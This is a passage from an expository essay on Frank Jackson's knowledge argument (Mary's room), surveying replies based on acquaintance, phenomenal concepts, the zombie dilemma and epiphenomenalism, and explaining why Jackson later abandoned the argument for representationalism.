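Defenders therefore need to show that acquaintance is a kind of knowledge but not knowledge of truths. Grzankowski and Tye compare it to love. It makes no sense to ask whether John's love for Bill is true or accurate, though we could ask that about a belief he has about Bill. In their view, knowing a colour is similarly about the colour without representing it as being any particular way.

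They admit that meeting a thing isn't always enough to know it. A person could sit in Trafalgar Square for a month without knowing London, or in silence with Brad Pitt for hours without knowing him. But the most basic sensible qualities, unlike London and Brad Pitt, are simple. One whiff of skunk is enough to know the smell, because the smell has no further parts to get to know.

Tye had said that this is a perfectly ordinary sense of "know", and Crane disagrees for three reasons:

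- Knowing a person or a place requires knowing some truths. Crane couldn't know Michael Tye if he had no idea who or what Tye was. Tye's acquaintance requires no truths.
- People know things more or less well. Crane has been to Athens a few times and would know it better if he learned how to walk from the Parthenon to Kolonaki. Tye's acquaintance with a shade is complete as soon as it begins.
- People still know Athens when they are asleep. Tye allowed that someone might stop knowing a shade moments after turning away from it.

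Crane thinks that Tye's acquaintance is a technical notion and that Tye gives no independent reason to believe in it. If Tye insists that people know a colour just by being conscious of it, he assumes what he needs to show. Crane also thinks Tye doesn't need the notion. When Mary first sees red, she learns that this is what experiencing red is like, because seeing things is an ordinary way of finding out about them.

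Grzankowski and Tye answer that Crane has shown only that knowing a person, knowing a place and knowing a quality each requires something different. Their account of how acquaintance lasts also partly answers his point about sleep. But they don't really explain what "Mary knows the colour" adds to "Mary sees the colour". Conee's idea that she has to notice the experience would add something, since a distracted Mary could see red without noticing the experience. However, Grzankowski and Tye hold that nobody can notice a thing without bringing it under some concept, and once Mary has done that, she seems close to having a thought about it.

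Philosophers still disagree about whether knowledge of things is a distinct kind of knowledge. In *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value*, Atiq (2021) argues that acquaintance with a sensible quality is itself a form of knowledge, not only a way of getting other knowledge. He thinks this best explains why "Edenic" perception, an imagined form of unmediated perception, strikes people as desirable for a knower. Its appeal is some evidence for his view, though people may value such perception because they expect to learn more truths from it.

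According to *Outline of a Logic of Knowledge of Acquaintance*, formal epistemologists have generally followed Jaakko Hintikka, who thought that claims about knowing a thing reduce to claims about knowing truths, or at least depend on them. Hintikka said that if his analysis was right, he had "in a sense disproved" a claim of Russell's. His view is plausible for knowing people and cities, as Crane's examples suggest. It is harder to say which truths someone must know to know the smell of skunk, unless one of them is that it smells like *this*.

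### Whether new truths come with it

Conee needs acquaintance to be a third kind of knowledge, and he needs Mary to gain it without learning any truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alter objects to the second claim. Alter can agree that nobody is acquainted with the quale of red without having had an experience of red, but add that once Mary is acquainted with it, she can learn something new, namely that an experience has this quale.

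Traditional theories of acquaintance support him. On the classical theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description*, being acquainted with pain can give someone the knowledge that she is in pain. Being acquainted with red, yellow and the relation of being darker can give her the knowledge that red is darker than yellow. Mary could have learned from a book that red is darker than yellow, but it is much less obvious that she could have learned from one what she would now express by saying that tomatoes look like *this* to other people.

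Marianna's mistake about the sky supports the same point. She did not become acquainted with a new colour when she corrected it, but she seems to have learned a truth that her acquaintance with blue had enabled her to think about.

Conee can reply that Mary and Marianna already knew these truths in other words. If the quale of red is a physical property, "tomatoes look like this" states the same fact as some sentence in Mary's textbooks. This reply is consistent, but Conee must then accept that Mary has a thought she couldn't have had before. At least part of her progress is that she knows an old fact in a new way, and acquaintance explains how she came to do so. Tye, Bigelow and Pargetter accept something like this. It seems the better position for a physicalist, because merely becoming acquainted with red doesn't explain why Mary would say that she has *found out* how tomatoes look.

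Crane concludes more generally that people can know some truths only if they have had certain experiences. He points out that such truths needn't be about anything non-physical. Still, a physicalist who agrees with him has to explain what is special about having the experience.

### Mark's pancreas

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gertler argues in *A defense of the knowledge argument* (1999) that a property dualist can explain why the most direct way to become familiar with a quale is to have an experience with that quale, but a physicalist cannot.

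People learn very little from being in most physical states. *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity* (Howell, 2007) describes Mark, who swallows a substance that puts his pancreas into a certain state. Mark can truly say "I am undergoing this state", but he has nothing like Mary's sense of discovery. If seeing red is also just a physical state, why does Mary learn so much more from being in it?

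The usual physicalist answer is that a person's thought about her current experience contains the experience itself. Gertler's *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism* discusses a version by Katalin Balog, who holds that the experience partly constitutes the concept a person applies to it. Joseph Levine objects that physical presence is not the same as awareness. A printed word contains ink, but that doesn't make it about ink or teach its readers anything about ink. Similarly, it is unclear why the physical presence of an experience in a thought should make the thinker aware of what the experience is like.

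Balog, and Howell in a later book, concede that physical theory leaves an explanatory gap. They reply that explanation depends on what people can understand, while physicalism is a claim about what exists, so a gap in explanation needn't mean a gap in the world. On their view, Mary's brain state could not have accompanied the look of green, but it will always seem to people that it could have. Howell accepts that this replaces a rift in the world with an "epistemological rift", and calls this "a rather significant admission".

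This answer protects physicalism from refutation but gives no reason to believe it. Gertler observes that most dualists also think phenomenal knowledge requires acquaintance. Physicalists who agree with them choose physicalism for other reasons, such as its simplicity or the problem of how non-physical qualia could have effects. She doubts those reasons are as strong as physicalists suppose.

Howell had argued in 2007 that the concession is unavoidable. In his view, every plausible reply that grants Mary a real discovery relies on acquaintance, including the replies that appeal to abilities or new concepts. If so, no objective theory of the world can be complete. A theory is objective in this sense if people can understand it fully without having to be in any particular state. Descriptions of causal roles meet this standard. So does a theory about particles that only one microscope can detect,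 because the microscope could indicate them with sounds as well as images. A theory of experience does not, because even God, Howell says, would need to experience red to understand such a theory fully.

Howell doesn't think the problem is that people can't put experiences into words. Some musicians hear a piece in their heads when they read the score. Similarly, he imagines "neuro-sight-readers", people born able to have an experience by reading a description of the corresponding brain state. They could tell each other about new experiences in print, but they would still understand an experience fully only by having it.

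Dualists face the same problem if they treat qualia as one more item in an objective theory, so Howell agrees with Churchland that adding ectoplasm to physics wouldn't help Mary. He recommends considering "subjective physicalism", the view that everything depends on the microphysical but people can understand some physical properties only by having certain experiences.

Howell's claim does not hold for every reply. Lewis thought that magic or future neuroscience could give someone the knowledge without the experience, so on his view nobody strictly needs to have had the experience. Howell could insist that such a person still wouldn't understand the experience fully until she had it, but then he would have to explain what she was missing. Lewis would say that she was missing nothing, since she could already recognise and imagine the experience.

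## The view that Mary learns an old fact through a new concept

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most physicalist philosophers accept that Mary finds out something true when she sees red, but deny that it is a new fact. On their view, she had already learned this fact from her textbooks, and now also knows it through a phenomenal concept, which she couldn't have had before she saw colours.

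### One planet, two names

People once called Venus the morning star when it appeared in the morning and the evening star when it appeared in the evening, without realising that these were the same thing. Suppose someone knows that the morning star is a planet but thinks the evening star is a real star. When she finds out that the evening star is a planet too, she learns something, but she already knew under the other name that Venus is a planet. In the same way, when John, who had forgotten that he was John, learned that he himself was in Amsterdam, he found out nothing new about where anybody was.

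Suppose seeing red is a certain brain state. Mary knows from her books that ripe tomatoes put people in that state. After her release, she can also think that tomatoes give people *this* experience. The same fact makes both thoughts true. But while in her room, she couldn't have reasoned her way to the second thought, because reasoning alone doesn't show that her scientific concept and her phenomenal concept refer to the same thing.

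Defenders of this view can also explain why Jackson's argument seems convincing. Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet point out in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* that, however much physical information people have, they can always think that all of it might be true while *this* feeling is absent. If the concept of the feeling is independent of physical concepts, this is to be expected, and it doesn't mean the feeling really could be absent.

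In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers calls physicalists who hold this view type-B materialists. They accept a gap between physical knowledge and knowledge of experience but deny that experience itself is nonphysical. Dennett and Lewis are type-A materialists, who deny even the gap in knowledge. Type-B materialists give up the claim that truths about experience can be deduced a priori from physical truths, and it is a further question whether a physicalist can do that.

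Mary's case differs from the Venus example because anyone who knows one of the planet's names can learn the other from a book, but Mary can't get her new concept that way. Defenders therefore have to explain what is special about phenomenal concepts, and to remain physicalists they have to do so in physical terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Mary's new concept has to explain why she gains knowledge. In *A Theory of Phenomenal Concepts* (2003), Tye found widespread agreement that physicalists should appeal to these concepts, but no agreement about their nature.

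### Recognising an experience

Brian Loar, whose 1990 paper is the classic defence of the view, thought that phenomenal concepts are concepts for recognising things. A hiker who knows no botany can learn to recognise a certain kind of cactus and, when she sees another, think that it is one of *those*. A botanist might think of the same kind by its scientific name, and the two could talk for some time before realising that they meant the same plant.

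In Loar's account, the thing Mary learns to recognise is a state of her own brain. Once she has seen red, further experiences of red trigger her concept, and the concept refers to the property that triggers it. She doesn't need neuroscience to use the concept, so even though she has read all about the brain state, she may not realise that it is the one she now recognises.

This view fits Mary's second sight of a tomato better than her first. Carruthers gave up a similar view because people can recognise only what they have experienced before, as he explains in *3. Reducing the Phenomenal*. Mary thinks "So this is what it is like to see color" the first time she sees any. She may form the concept at that moment and use it for recognition afterwards, but then recognition doesn't explain her first thought, which is the one Jackson's argument is about.

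Block raises a different objection in *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*. An experience could trigger a concept that has nothing experiential in it, much as smoke triggers an alarm that contains no smoke. Block thinks such a concept can't explain what Mary learned, because she learned how an experience feels. He acknowledges that Loar's view involves more than triggering, since Loar also thought that an experience presents itself to the thinker directly rather than through a further property.

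### Pointing at an experience

John Perry, in 2001, compared Mary's discovery to learning something we express with words like "I", "now" or "this". Somebody who has memorised the whole calendar can still learn that today is Sunday, and nobody thinks that this refutes physicalism. When Mary looks at the sky, she thinks, "Oh, so having blue experiences is like this". On Perry's account, "this" refers to a physical property of the experience she is having. She couldn't have thought this in her room because she had no such experience there.

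Stalnaker objects that Perry's comparisons fit only the later step in Mary's learning. Finding out that today is Sunday is like Marianna finding out which of the colours she has seen is the colour of the sky. Pointing doesn't explain how she first learned what seeing blue is like.

Mary's discovery differs from John's in another way. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, observes that not knowing who or where you are is a kind of ignorance only you can have. He could know every objective fact and still not know that he is David Chalmers, but nobody else who knew all those facts could be ignorant of this in the same way. Mary's ignorance is different, because a colleague who had spent her life in the black-and-white room next door, with the same books, wouldn't know what it is like for Mary to see a tomato either. This seems decisive against the comparison with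 John, and it supports Jackson's distinction between the quality of Fred's experience and Fred's knowledge that he himself is having it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker thinks some information can't be separated from the situation in which people express it. For example, a bomb disposal expert might point at the ground and say that a bomb is buried *there* and will explode within five minutes unless they defuse it *now*. A person in another city might know the exact coordinates and the time of detonation, but on Stalnaker's view would still not know what the expert knows. Stoljar replies that the person in the other city can't think the expert's thought, whereas Mary could think in her room about what she would later learn, since she could wonder whether it was true. This reply won't persuade anyone who believes that Mary lacked the concept she needed to wonder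 this.

### Using an experience to think about it

Pointing also seems too distant a relation. When people think about a pain they are having, the pain seems to be present in the thought in a way that a table isn't when they point at it. The philosopher Janet Levin thinks pointing is enough, but David Papineau and Katalin Balog think the experience is part of the thought.

In 2002, Papineau modelled phenomenal concepts on quotation. A writer can mention a word by putting the word itself between quotation marks. He proposed that a phenomenal concept has the form "the experience: ___", with a current or imagined experience filling the gap. Mary couldn't fill the gap with an experience of red until she had seen something red.

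He later rejected this model because it relied on a general concept of experience. If people get that concept by noticing what particular experiences have in common, they must already be able to think about those experiences, which is what the model was supposed to explain. If they get it from everyday psychology, where experiences are inner causes of behaviour, then epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no effects, would contradict itself. It may be false, but it doesn't seem self-contradictory.

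Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, starts from how people think about things they see. You notice a bird at the bottom of your garden, and your brain stores a sensory template, which becomes active again whenever you see the bird or picture it. You attach information to the template, and the kind of information determines what you are thinking about. If you notice that the bird is missing a claw and expect the same next time, you are thinking about that particular bird. If you expect other birds like it to have the same diet, you are thinking about the species. And if you use the template to keep track of something that stops when you close your eyes and goes fuzzy when you are tired, you are thinking about your experience of seeing the bird.

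These are much like the templates in Lewis's machine, except that for Papineau they are parts of thoughts that can be true or false. Mary couldn't think that seeing red is *that* experience, because the human visual system forms a template for red only after something red has activated it. Papineau regards this as an accident of human biology. If people were born with the template, Mary could imagine red before leaving her room, and physicalists would have no knowledge argument to answer.

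Tim Crane and Scott Sturgeon raised a problem for the idea that Mary thinks about an experience by using it. Some time after leaving her room, Mary might think, "I am not now having or imagining that experience." This could be true, but if her concept always required the experience or an imagined copy of it, thinking the thought would make it false. Papineau answers that she can copy what she knows about the experience into a mental file that isn't sensory, and then think about red without picturing it, though she still needed the experience to start the file.

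That deals with the difficulty, but Papineau's account raises another. He accepts that phenomenal concepts refer to experiences because of the information they gather, not because of how they feel, so a state with no feel could refer to the same experience for the same reason. It is then hard to see why having Mary's new concept amounts to knowing what red is like, when she could already refer to the experience before she left her room.

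Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, gives the experience a more important role. When a person thinks about a pain she is having, the pain is part of her concept, and this is why the concept refers to pain. Her thoughts about water, by contrast, could use any neurons that are connected to water in the right way. Since a thought about a current pain contains the pain, there is always something it is like to think it. Thoughts about past pains and other people's pains depend on these first-person thoughts. The pain concept also has no built-in link to any description of pain, so on Balog's account no amount of information about the brain explains why pain feels as it does.

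Levine offered his comparison with the ink in a printed word as an objection to this account. To answer it, Balog has to show that including an experience in a thought also makes the thinker aware of what the experience is like.

### Whether a second concept needs a second property

In the case of Venus, the two names pick out the planet by two properties, being visible in the morning and being visible in the evening. That is why it was news that they named the same thing. If Mary's two concepts work in the same way, she now picks out the brain state by a property that wasn't in her books, and this property looks non-physical. The objection goes back to J. J. C. Smart, who reported it in 1959 and thought he had first heard it from Max Black. Stephen White has done most to develop it. Following Block's discussion, it runs roughly as follows:

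1. Suppose that a certain feeling is a brain state and that nobody could discover this by reasoning alone.
2. Then the phenomenal concept and the scientific concept pick out the state by different properties.
3. The phenomenal concept doesn't do so by a physical property, because people who have the concept can't work out from it any physical description of the feeling.
4. Nor does it do so by a causal role, because then it would be a functional concept, and Mary could have had it in her room.
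5. So it picks out the state by a non-physical property.

Loar rejects step 2. He holds that a phenomenal concept refers directly, not through a further property. He defends this by arguing that dualists say the same about phenomenal concepts, so physicalists may say it too. Chalmers replies that this is harder for physicalists to say, because they must then explain how a brain state could present itself to someone in this way, and Loar doesn't explain it.

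Block keeps the two properties but argues that both can be physical. With a brain scanner, people identify the state by its effects on instruments. With the phenomenal concept, which contains a sample of the feeling, they identify it by the feeling itself. This involves no extra property, so if the feeling is physical, the property by which people identify it is physical too.

To answer step 3, Block imagines someone who points to something as "that very wet thing". She picks it out by the fact that it is covered in water, which is a physical property because water is H2O. She can do this even if she has never heard of hydrogen or oxygen. People can therefore pick something out by a physical property without being able to describe that property in physical terms.

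Block is right that the objection doesn't establish a non-physical property. But his example depends on the difference between how water seems and what it is, and a dualist can repeat that a feeling, unlike water, has no hidden nature. Block thinks the dualist would need a powerful argument for that claim.

### Whether the concept reveals what the experience is

Goff argued that physicalists who say Mary learns an old fact through a new concept have to deny that the concept reveals the nature of the experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the knowledge argument doesn't refute physicalism without the further claim that the concept does reveal the experience's nature.

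Tye replied in 1995 that seeing blue has a physical nature, but that nobody can fully understand it without a phenomenal concept. This explains why Mary's understanding was incomplete. But Tye thereby concedes that people who read a complete physical description may still not understand something about the experience, which brings him rather close to Jackson.

Balog's more careful answer is that the concept reveals what having the experience is like, because the experience is there in the thought. The concept doesn't break the experience down into physical or functional parts, and in that sense it doesn't reveal the experience's nature. Balog suggests that physicalists should say that the experience is present in the thought and avoid saying that people grasp its essence.

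Papineau discusses a related argument made by some dualists. If rivers and lakes had turned out to contain some other clear liquid, the word "water" would have referred to that liquid. The concept of pain seems different, since no discovery could show that it refers to something else. These dualists argue that people can discover a necessary truth only when they use concepts like that of water, because only such concepts leave them ignorant of a thing's essential nature. They conclude that if pain were a brain state, anyone with the concept of pain should be able to tell by reasoning alone.

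Papineau doubts the general rule but is willing to grant it. He finds it unsurprising that phenomenal concepts would be an exception, because they use the experiences they refer to. Presumably the concept of pain refers to pain because pain is part of it, whether or not the thinker knows what pain really is. The reply is consistent, but it gives a dualist no reason to believe that pain has a hidden nature.

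### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can support both of the claims type-B materialists want to make. The first is that some feature of human psychology, such as having concepts that contain experiences, explains why Mary learns what she does. The second is that physics explains that feature.

The argument uses zombies, the imaginary physical duplicates of people that have no experiences. Most type-B materialists believe that zombies are conceivable but impossible, and Chalmers needs only that they are conceivable. He uses "explain" for explanations that leave no gap, so that anyone who understood the underlying facts would see why the rest had to be true. He also speaks of a person's "epistemic situation", meaning which of her beliefs are true, how well justified they are, and whether they tell her anything of substance. Informally, the steps are:

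1. If people can conceive of physical duplicates of themselves that lack the feature, then physics doesn't explain the feature.
2. If people can't conceive of such duplicates, then zombies, as people conceive of them, have the feature.
3. Zombies don't share the epistemic situation of conscious people.
4. If zombies have the feature but don't share that situation, the feature doesn't explain it.
5. So either physics doesn't explain the feature, or the feature doesn't explain the epistemic situation of conscious people.

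The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Chalmers supports with the story of Zombie Mary. When Zombie Mary leaves her black-and-white room, she becomes able to sort red things together, and perhaps she can think, "I am in this state now." But "all is dark inside", and unlike Mary, she doesn't find out what red is like, because for her there is nothing it is like.

Chalmers also imagines two zombies arguing about consciousness. One says that it is nothing more than certain functions, and the other insists that it is something more. Dualists and type-B materialists would both side with the second if the debate were between people, but the first seems to be right when the debaters are zombies.

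Chalmers applies the dilemma to the quotation model by imagining an engineer who builds a system that embeds one of its own internal states in a representation of the form "that state: —". The system might know that it is in *this* state, but there is no reason to expect that it would know anything different if the engineer replaced that state with another that did the same job. Chalmers calls an account like this "thin". It is easy to explain physically, but it doesn't explain what Mary learns. If the engineer instead starts with a state that already has a feel, the account is "thick" and may explain what Mary learns, but it takes consciousness for granted. Chalmers classes Perry's and Papineau's accounts as thin and Loar's as thick.

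A physicalist could deny step 3 and say that Zombie Mary does make a discovery. Perhaps zombies have some other inner condition, "schmonsciousness", and know it as well as people know their experiences. Chalmers answers that, whether or not such beings are conceivable, the zombies people conceive of have a much poorer inner life, not a different one that is equally rich.

Balog accepts that physics doesn't explain the feature when it is described in terms of experience, and that the feature doesn't explain what Mary knows when it is described in physical terms. But physics does explain the feature under a physical description, and the feature does explain Mary's knowledge under a description that mentions what her experience is like. If physicalism is true, the two descriptions are of the same fact. Reasoning alone can't show that they are, so a gap remains in the explanation, but type-B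 materialists never accepted that such a gap must mean there are two facts.

Balog calls the result a stalemate, because each side can answer the other if it is allowed to keep its own starting assumption. She thinks philosophers will have to choose between physicalism and its rivals by comparing them as a whole, for instance on how simple they are and how well they explain the mind's effects on the body. Malatesti, in *Thinking about Phenomenal Concepts*, agrees that the dilemma doesn't advance the debate. Murillo-Lara (2023), in *Leaving the Dream Behind*, argues that Chalmers is wrong about why zombies couldn't share our epistemic situation.

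Chalmers claims only that phenomenal concepts don't support type-B materialism, not that the dilemma refutes it. Balog's reply doesn't really overturn that claim. She says her account explains, in a way physicalists can accept, why people find a gap between brains and experiences. But her explanation works only if it mentions what experiences are like, and she admits that no physical description makes this intelligible. Physicalists can use her account to defend their view, but it gives others little reason to be persuaded.

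The knowledge argument may be easier to answer than arguments about zombies. Chalmers mentions in passing that a physicalist might use phenomenal concepts only to explain Mary's new knowledge, and deal with zombies in some other way. The physicalist would then have to show that Mary could learn in her room how phenomenal concepts work. On Papineau's account this seems possible. Mary could read that human brains form templates for red only after seeing it, and predict that she will think a new kind of thought about a brain state she already knows about. Chalmers would still ask why she learns what red is like by having that thought, but Mary's surprise alone would no longer be evidence against physicalism.

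### Borrowed concepts

Derek Ball and Michael Tye each argued in 2009 that there are no phenomenal concepts of the required sort, because nobody needs to have an experience to have a concept of it. People often borrow concepts from those who know more. A driver who has only overheard mechanics talking about carburettors can wonder whether hers needs replacing, and her thought is about carburettors because the mechanics' thoughts are. Mary reads what other people write about seeing red and uses the word as they do. So according to Ball and Tye, she already has the concept she will use when she leaves her room.

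If they are right, Mary doesn't learn an old fact through a *new* concept. Ball thinks the knowledge argument fails too, because it also depends on phenomenal concepts. This is less convincing, since Jackson's argument didn't mention special concepts. A person can understand a claim without knowing whether it is true, as the driver does when she wonders about her carburettor. Perhaps Mary understood the right claim about how red looks but didn't yet know it was true.

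Alter replied in 2013 that having a concept is different from mastering it. A driver who thinks a carburettor is part of the brakes has the concept of a carburettor but hasn't mastered it. Mary may have borrowed a concept of seeing red, but Alter thinks she masters it only after her release. Defenders of the knowledge argument can add that nobody masters such a concept without having the experience.

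Physicalists can give the same answer, that Mary comes to know an old fact through a concept she has newly mastered. They then need to explain what mastering the concept involves. The driver could master her concept by reading a manual, but Mary has read everything and still hasn't mastered hers. If mastering the concept just *is* knowing what red is like, then saying that she masters it on her release only repeats that she learns something. Papineau's templates would make the explanation more informative, since she could master the concept by acquiring a template for red. But physicalists would still have to explain why having that template amounts to knowing what red is like.

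## Why Jackson gave the argument up

Jackson gave up the knowledge argument because of an objection to epiphenomenalism, the view of qualia he had combined it with, and not because any of these replies persuaded him. According to epiphenomenalism, when a burn hurts and a person pulls her hand away, the pain doesn't cause her to do it.

### Film fists, bear coats and football results

In 1982 Jackson argued only that qualia make no difference to the *physical* world. He left open the possibility that they affect other mental states, and thought there was some reason to believe they do, since people somehow become aware of their qualia.

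The obvious objection is that people avoid pain because it hurts. Jackson replied that one event may seem to cause another when a third event causes both. In a Western, the image of Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen, and then the image of John Wayne's head moves the same way. It looks as if the first image causes the second, and similar images follow each other in many other films. But the projector and the film produce both images, and neither image affects the other. In the same way, a brain event could cause both the hurtfulness of a pain and the flinch that follows.

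Evolution raises a different problem. Qualia presumably evolved, since the earliest forms of life had none, but it is hard to see how they could help an animal survive if they have no physical effects. Jackson replied that qualia could be a by-product of brain processes that do help animals survive, just as the weight of a polar bear's coat is a by-product of its warmth. The weight only slows the bear down, but a warm coat had to be heavy.

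People also judge from behaviour that dogs have feelings and stones don't, which seems unreasonable if feelings never cause behaviour. Jackson answered that someone who reads in *The Times* that Spurs won has good evidence that *The Telegraph* reports it too, although neither paper copies the other. The reader reasons from one report back to the match, and from the match to the other report. An epiphenomenalist can likewise reason from a person's behaviour back to what happens in her brain, and from that to her qualia.

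These replies show at most that epiphenomenalism could be true, which was all Jackson wanted from them. He agreed with critics that such qualia explain nothing and that nobody understands how they fit into the world science describes. He attributed this to human limits, because natural selection never favoured creatures who could understand such things. He imagined intelligent sea slugs whose science works well on the ocean floor and whose "tough-minded" philosophers are sure it can describe everything. Humans can see that these philosophers are wrong, and some superior being might think the same about human physicalists.

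### What makes Mary believe it

Michael Watkins turned Jackson's position against itself in *The knowledge argument against the knowledge argument* (1989). When Mary sees a tomato, something in her brain makes her believe that she has found out what red looks like. If qualia have no effects, she would have believed this even if her experience had had no quale at all. Watkins concluded that her belief isn't justified, so she hasn't learned anything. Nagasawa (2009), in *The Knowledge Argument and Epiphenomenalism*, finds the same reasoning in Fredrik Stjernberg and Neil Campbell. In outline:

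1. If epiphenomenalism is true, qualia don't cause Mary's beliefs about them.
2. If qualia don't cause her beliefs about them, she can't learn about them on her release.
3. The knowledge argument requires that she does learn about them.
4. So epiphenomenalism and the knowledge argument can't both be right.

Campbell pointed to Jackson's remark that Mary will not say "ho, hum". If she gasps because of what she has discovered, the look of red has had a physical effect on her.

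Nagasawa thinks the objection fails. Jackson had allowed that qualia might affect other mental states, so perhaps the look of red does cause Mary's belief about it. But if that belief then makes her gasp, the look of red has indirectly had a physical effect, so an epiphenomenalist must also deny that the belief makes her gasp. Nagasawa accepts that it is implausible to deny that qualia cause Mary's exclamations, but he considers this a general difficulty for epiphenomenalism, not an inconsistency.

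Nagasawa also argues that people can know about something that didn't cause their belief. Suppose Tom tells Sally on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday. Sally knows he will go, but his trip can't have caused her belief, because it hasn't happened yet. Tom's intention causes both the trip and her belief. If a common cause is enough, Mary can know about the look of red, since one brain state causes both the quale and her belief. Someone might object that Sally has seen people carry out their intentions before, whereas Mary has never observed brain states producing qualia. Nagasawa replies that this difference doesn't affect whether there is a causal connection. That is true, but it may well affect whether Mary's belief is reasonable.

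Nagasawa proposes that Mary's knowledge of a quale partly consists of the quale, so the quale doesn't have to cause that knowledge. Balog says something similar about phenomenal concepts, and a dualist can borrow the idea. This proposal is probably the best answer to Watkins, and if it works, a person can consistently accept both epiphenomenalism and the knowledge argument.

Epiphenomenalism is still hard to believe. A physical copy of Mary without qualia would gasp just as she does, and a physical copy of Jackson would have written the same papers about qualia. Jackson came to see this as a serious problem. In Garvey's interview *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* (2011), he recalls thinking that a dualist should admit that "these extra properties which I believe in aren't guiding my pen". He came to see his 1982 defence of the view as "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common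 sense".

### The postscripts of 1995 and 1998

Jackson's change of mind took several years. Nagasawa cites Jackson's 1995 "Postscript" together with the papers in which he rejects the argument. But Alter's *Précis of The Matter of Consciousness* (2024) lists it with the 1982 and 1986 papers as a source of the argument, which Alter defends. The change is clearer in 1996, when Jackson and David Braddon-Mitchell called the objection about epiphenomenalism the most powerful reply they knew. Jackson named it the "there must be a reply" reply, because it suggests that the knowledge argument contains a mistake without identifying it. He announced in 1998 that he had changed his mind.

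*Postscript on Qualia* (1998) gives Jackson's reasons, starting with what causes people's knowledge of their experiences. Seeing red leaves a trace in memory, which is why a person still knows what red looks like when she isn't looking at anything red. A false trace would do just as well, so Jackson now thought it had always been wrong to say that nobody could know what red looks like without having seen it. He then proposed a rough rule that people shouldn't hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of what caused them requires. Physical causes fully explain how Mary comes to know what red looks like, so Jackson concluded that what she learns had better not go beyond the physical.

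He also withdrew the newspaper reply. A reader can infer one newspaper's report of a match from another's because she knows that matches cause reports, and she knows this only through the effects newspapers have had on her. Epiphenomenal qualia have never affected anyone's brain, so nobody could have learned through their effects that brains produce them.

Jackson came to think that qualia can in principle be deduced from the physical facts in the actual world, but not in every possible world, so he did not conclude that dualism is impossible. He compared qualia with motion. An object's motion may be nothing more than its being at different places at different times, in which case anyone who knows where it is at every moment can work out everything about its motion. But if there is also a further property that explains why the object is at those places, knowing its positions is not enough.

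Jackson's rule causes less trouble for dualists who think that qualia have physical effects. Robinson (2016), in *Why Frank should not have jilted Mary*, points out that the knowledge argument leads to epiphenomenalism only if we also assume that physical events have only physical causes, and he does not think we have to assume this. If the look of red acts on Mary's brain, she can follow Jackson's rule and still believe that she has learned a non-physical fact. Jackson dismissed this kind of dualism in one short sentence, as simply false. Most philosophers would agree with him, but his rule gives dualists like Robinson no new reason to change their minds.

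### Seeing red without anything red

Jackson still had to find the mistake in the argument. He told Garvey that for a while he was sure there was one but couldn't say where it was, and that it can't have been obvious, since so many clever people disagreed about it. He gives his fullest answer in *Mind and Illusion* (2003).

Jackson's reason for giving up the argument starts from an observation by the philosopher G. E. Moore. If you look at a ripe tomato and try to attend to your experience rather than to the tomato, you find only redness and roundness, which seem to belong to the tomato. When your vision is blurred, the things around you look blurred. Moore called experience "diaphanous" for this reason. Jackson assumes this about colour experience, though he allows that how much a person dislikes a pain may be part of how it feels.

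Jackson now thinks the most important thing about experience is that it *represents* the world as being a certain way and can be right or wrong about it. He thinks his earlier view left this out. On that view, when something looks red, there is a red item in the mind, known as a sense datum. But a red item wouldn't represent anything by itself. Someone who holds up a red card might mean that her car is red, or she might mean that it isn't red.

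Jackson holds that redness is a property that the experience of seeing a red tomato represents the tomato as having. Nothing in the mind has to be red, just as a forecast of snow doesn't have to be cold. In his view, dualists confuse a property that an experience represents with one that something actually has. They insist, as he once did, that the redness of seeing red has no place in physics. If they are right, he says, physicalists should deny that anything has this redness. Similarly, people who believe in fairies represent the world as containing something non-physical, and this is no problem for physicalism.

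The answer works only if how an experience feels is *entirely* a matter of how it represents things. Jackson gives two reasons to think so. First, any change in how an experience feels comes with a change in what it represents. For example, if an experience of red becomes brighter, it represents something as brighter. Second, a person can't describe her experience of a tomato without mentioning how it represents things as being, whereas she can describe the lines on a weather map without mentioning the air pressure they represent. The first reason is weak, because a dualist can agree that feel and representation always change together and attribute this to a law of nature. The second is better, though a dualist could say that people just lack separate words for how experiences feel.

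### Why red seems so simple

Red seems to be a simple, non-physical quality. If nothing has such a quality, physicalists should explain why it seems that way. Jackson had already suggested in 1998 that red seems that way because colour vision is so quick.

To find out how one thing relates to many others, people usually have to collect information and put it together. You would have to do this to learn whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year, whereas you can see at a glance that a ball is round. Jackson thinks colour vision is an exception because it gives us relational information at a glance. According to one theory, it evolved to help animals find food by detecting complicated optical patterns that edible things share and the surrounding forest lacks. Yet people see that a fruit is red as quickly as they see that it is round, so red seems to be a simple property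 of the fruit itself, like its shape. No physical property is like that, and people conclude that red is non-physical.

In 1998 Jackson thought this quick information was about what goes on inside the perceiver. By 2003 he thought it was about her surroundings, a view that fits Moore's observation better.

The speed at which we recognise red explains why it might seem simpler than it is, but less clearly why it should seem non-physical. Jackson mentions that the acceptable pronunciations of a word share a pattern that programmers found hard to capture. People recognise a spoken word immediately, yet they aren't tempted to think that being the word "tomato" is a non-physical quality of a sound. Perhaps the difference is that listeners can hear the parts of a word, while red doesn't seem to have any parts, in which case speed isn't the whole explanation.

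### Five features of a feeling

A person with her eyes shut can believe that there is something red and round in front of her. Her belief represents what seeing the thing would represent, but it doesn't feel like seeing. People with blindsight, who can guess correctly about things they have no experience of seeing, don't have the feel either. Jackson can't say that experiences contain an extra sensory ingredient, since he has argued that the feel is entirely a matter of representation. He looks instead for what is special about the way experiences represent, and finds five features:

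1. They are rich. Sight represents colour, shape, location, size, orientation and motion.
2. Their parts are inseparable. A sentence can mention a thing's colour and leave out its shape, but a visual experience can't.
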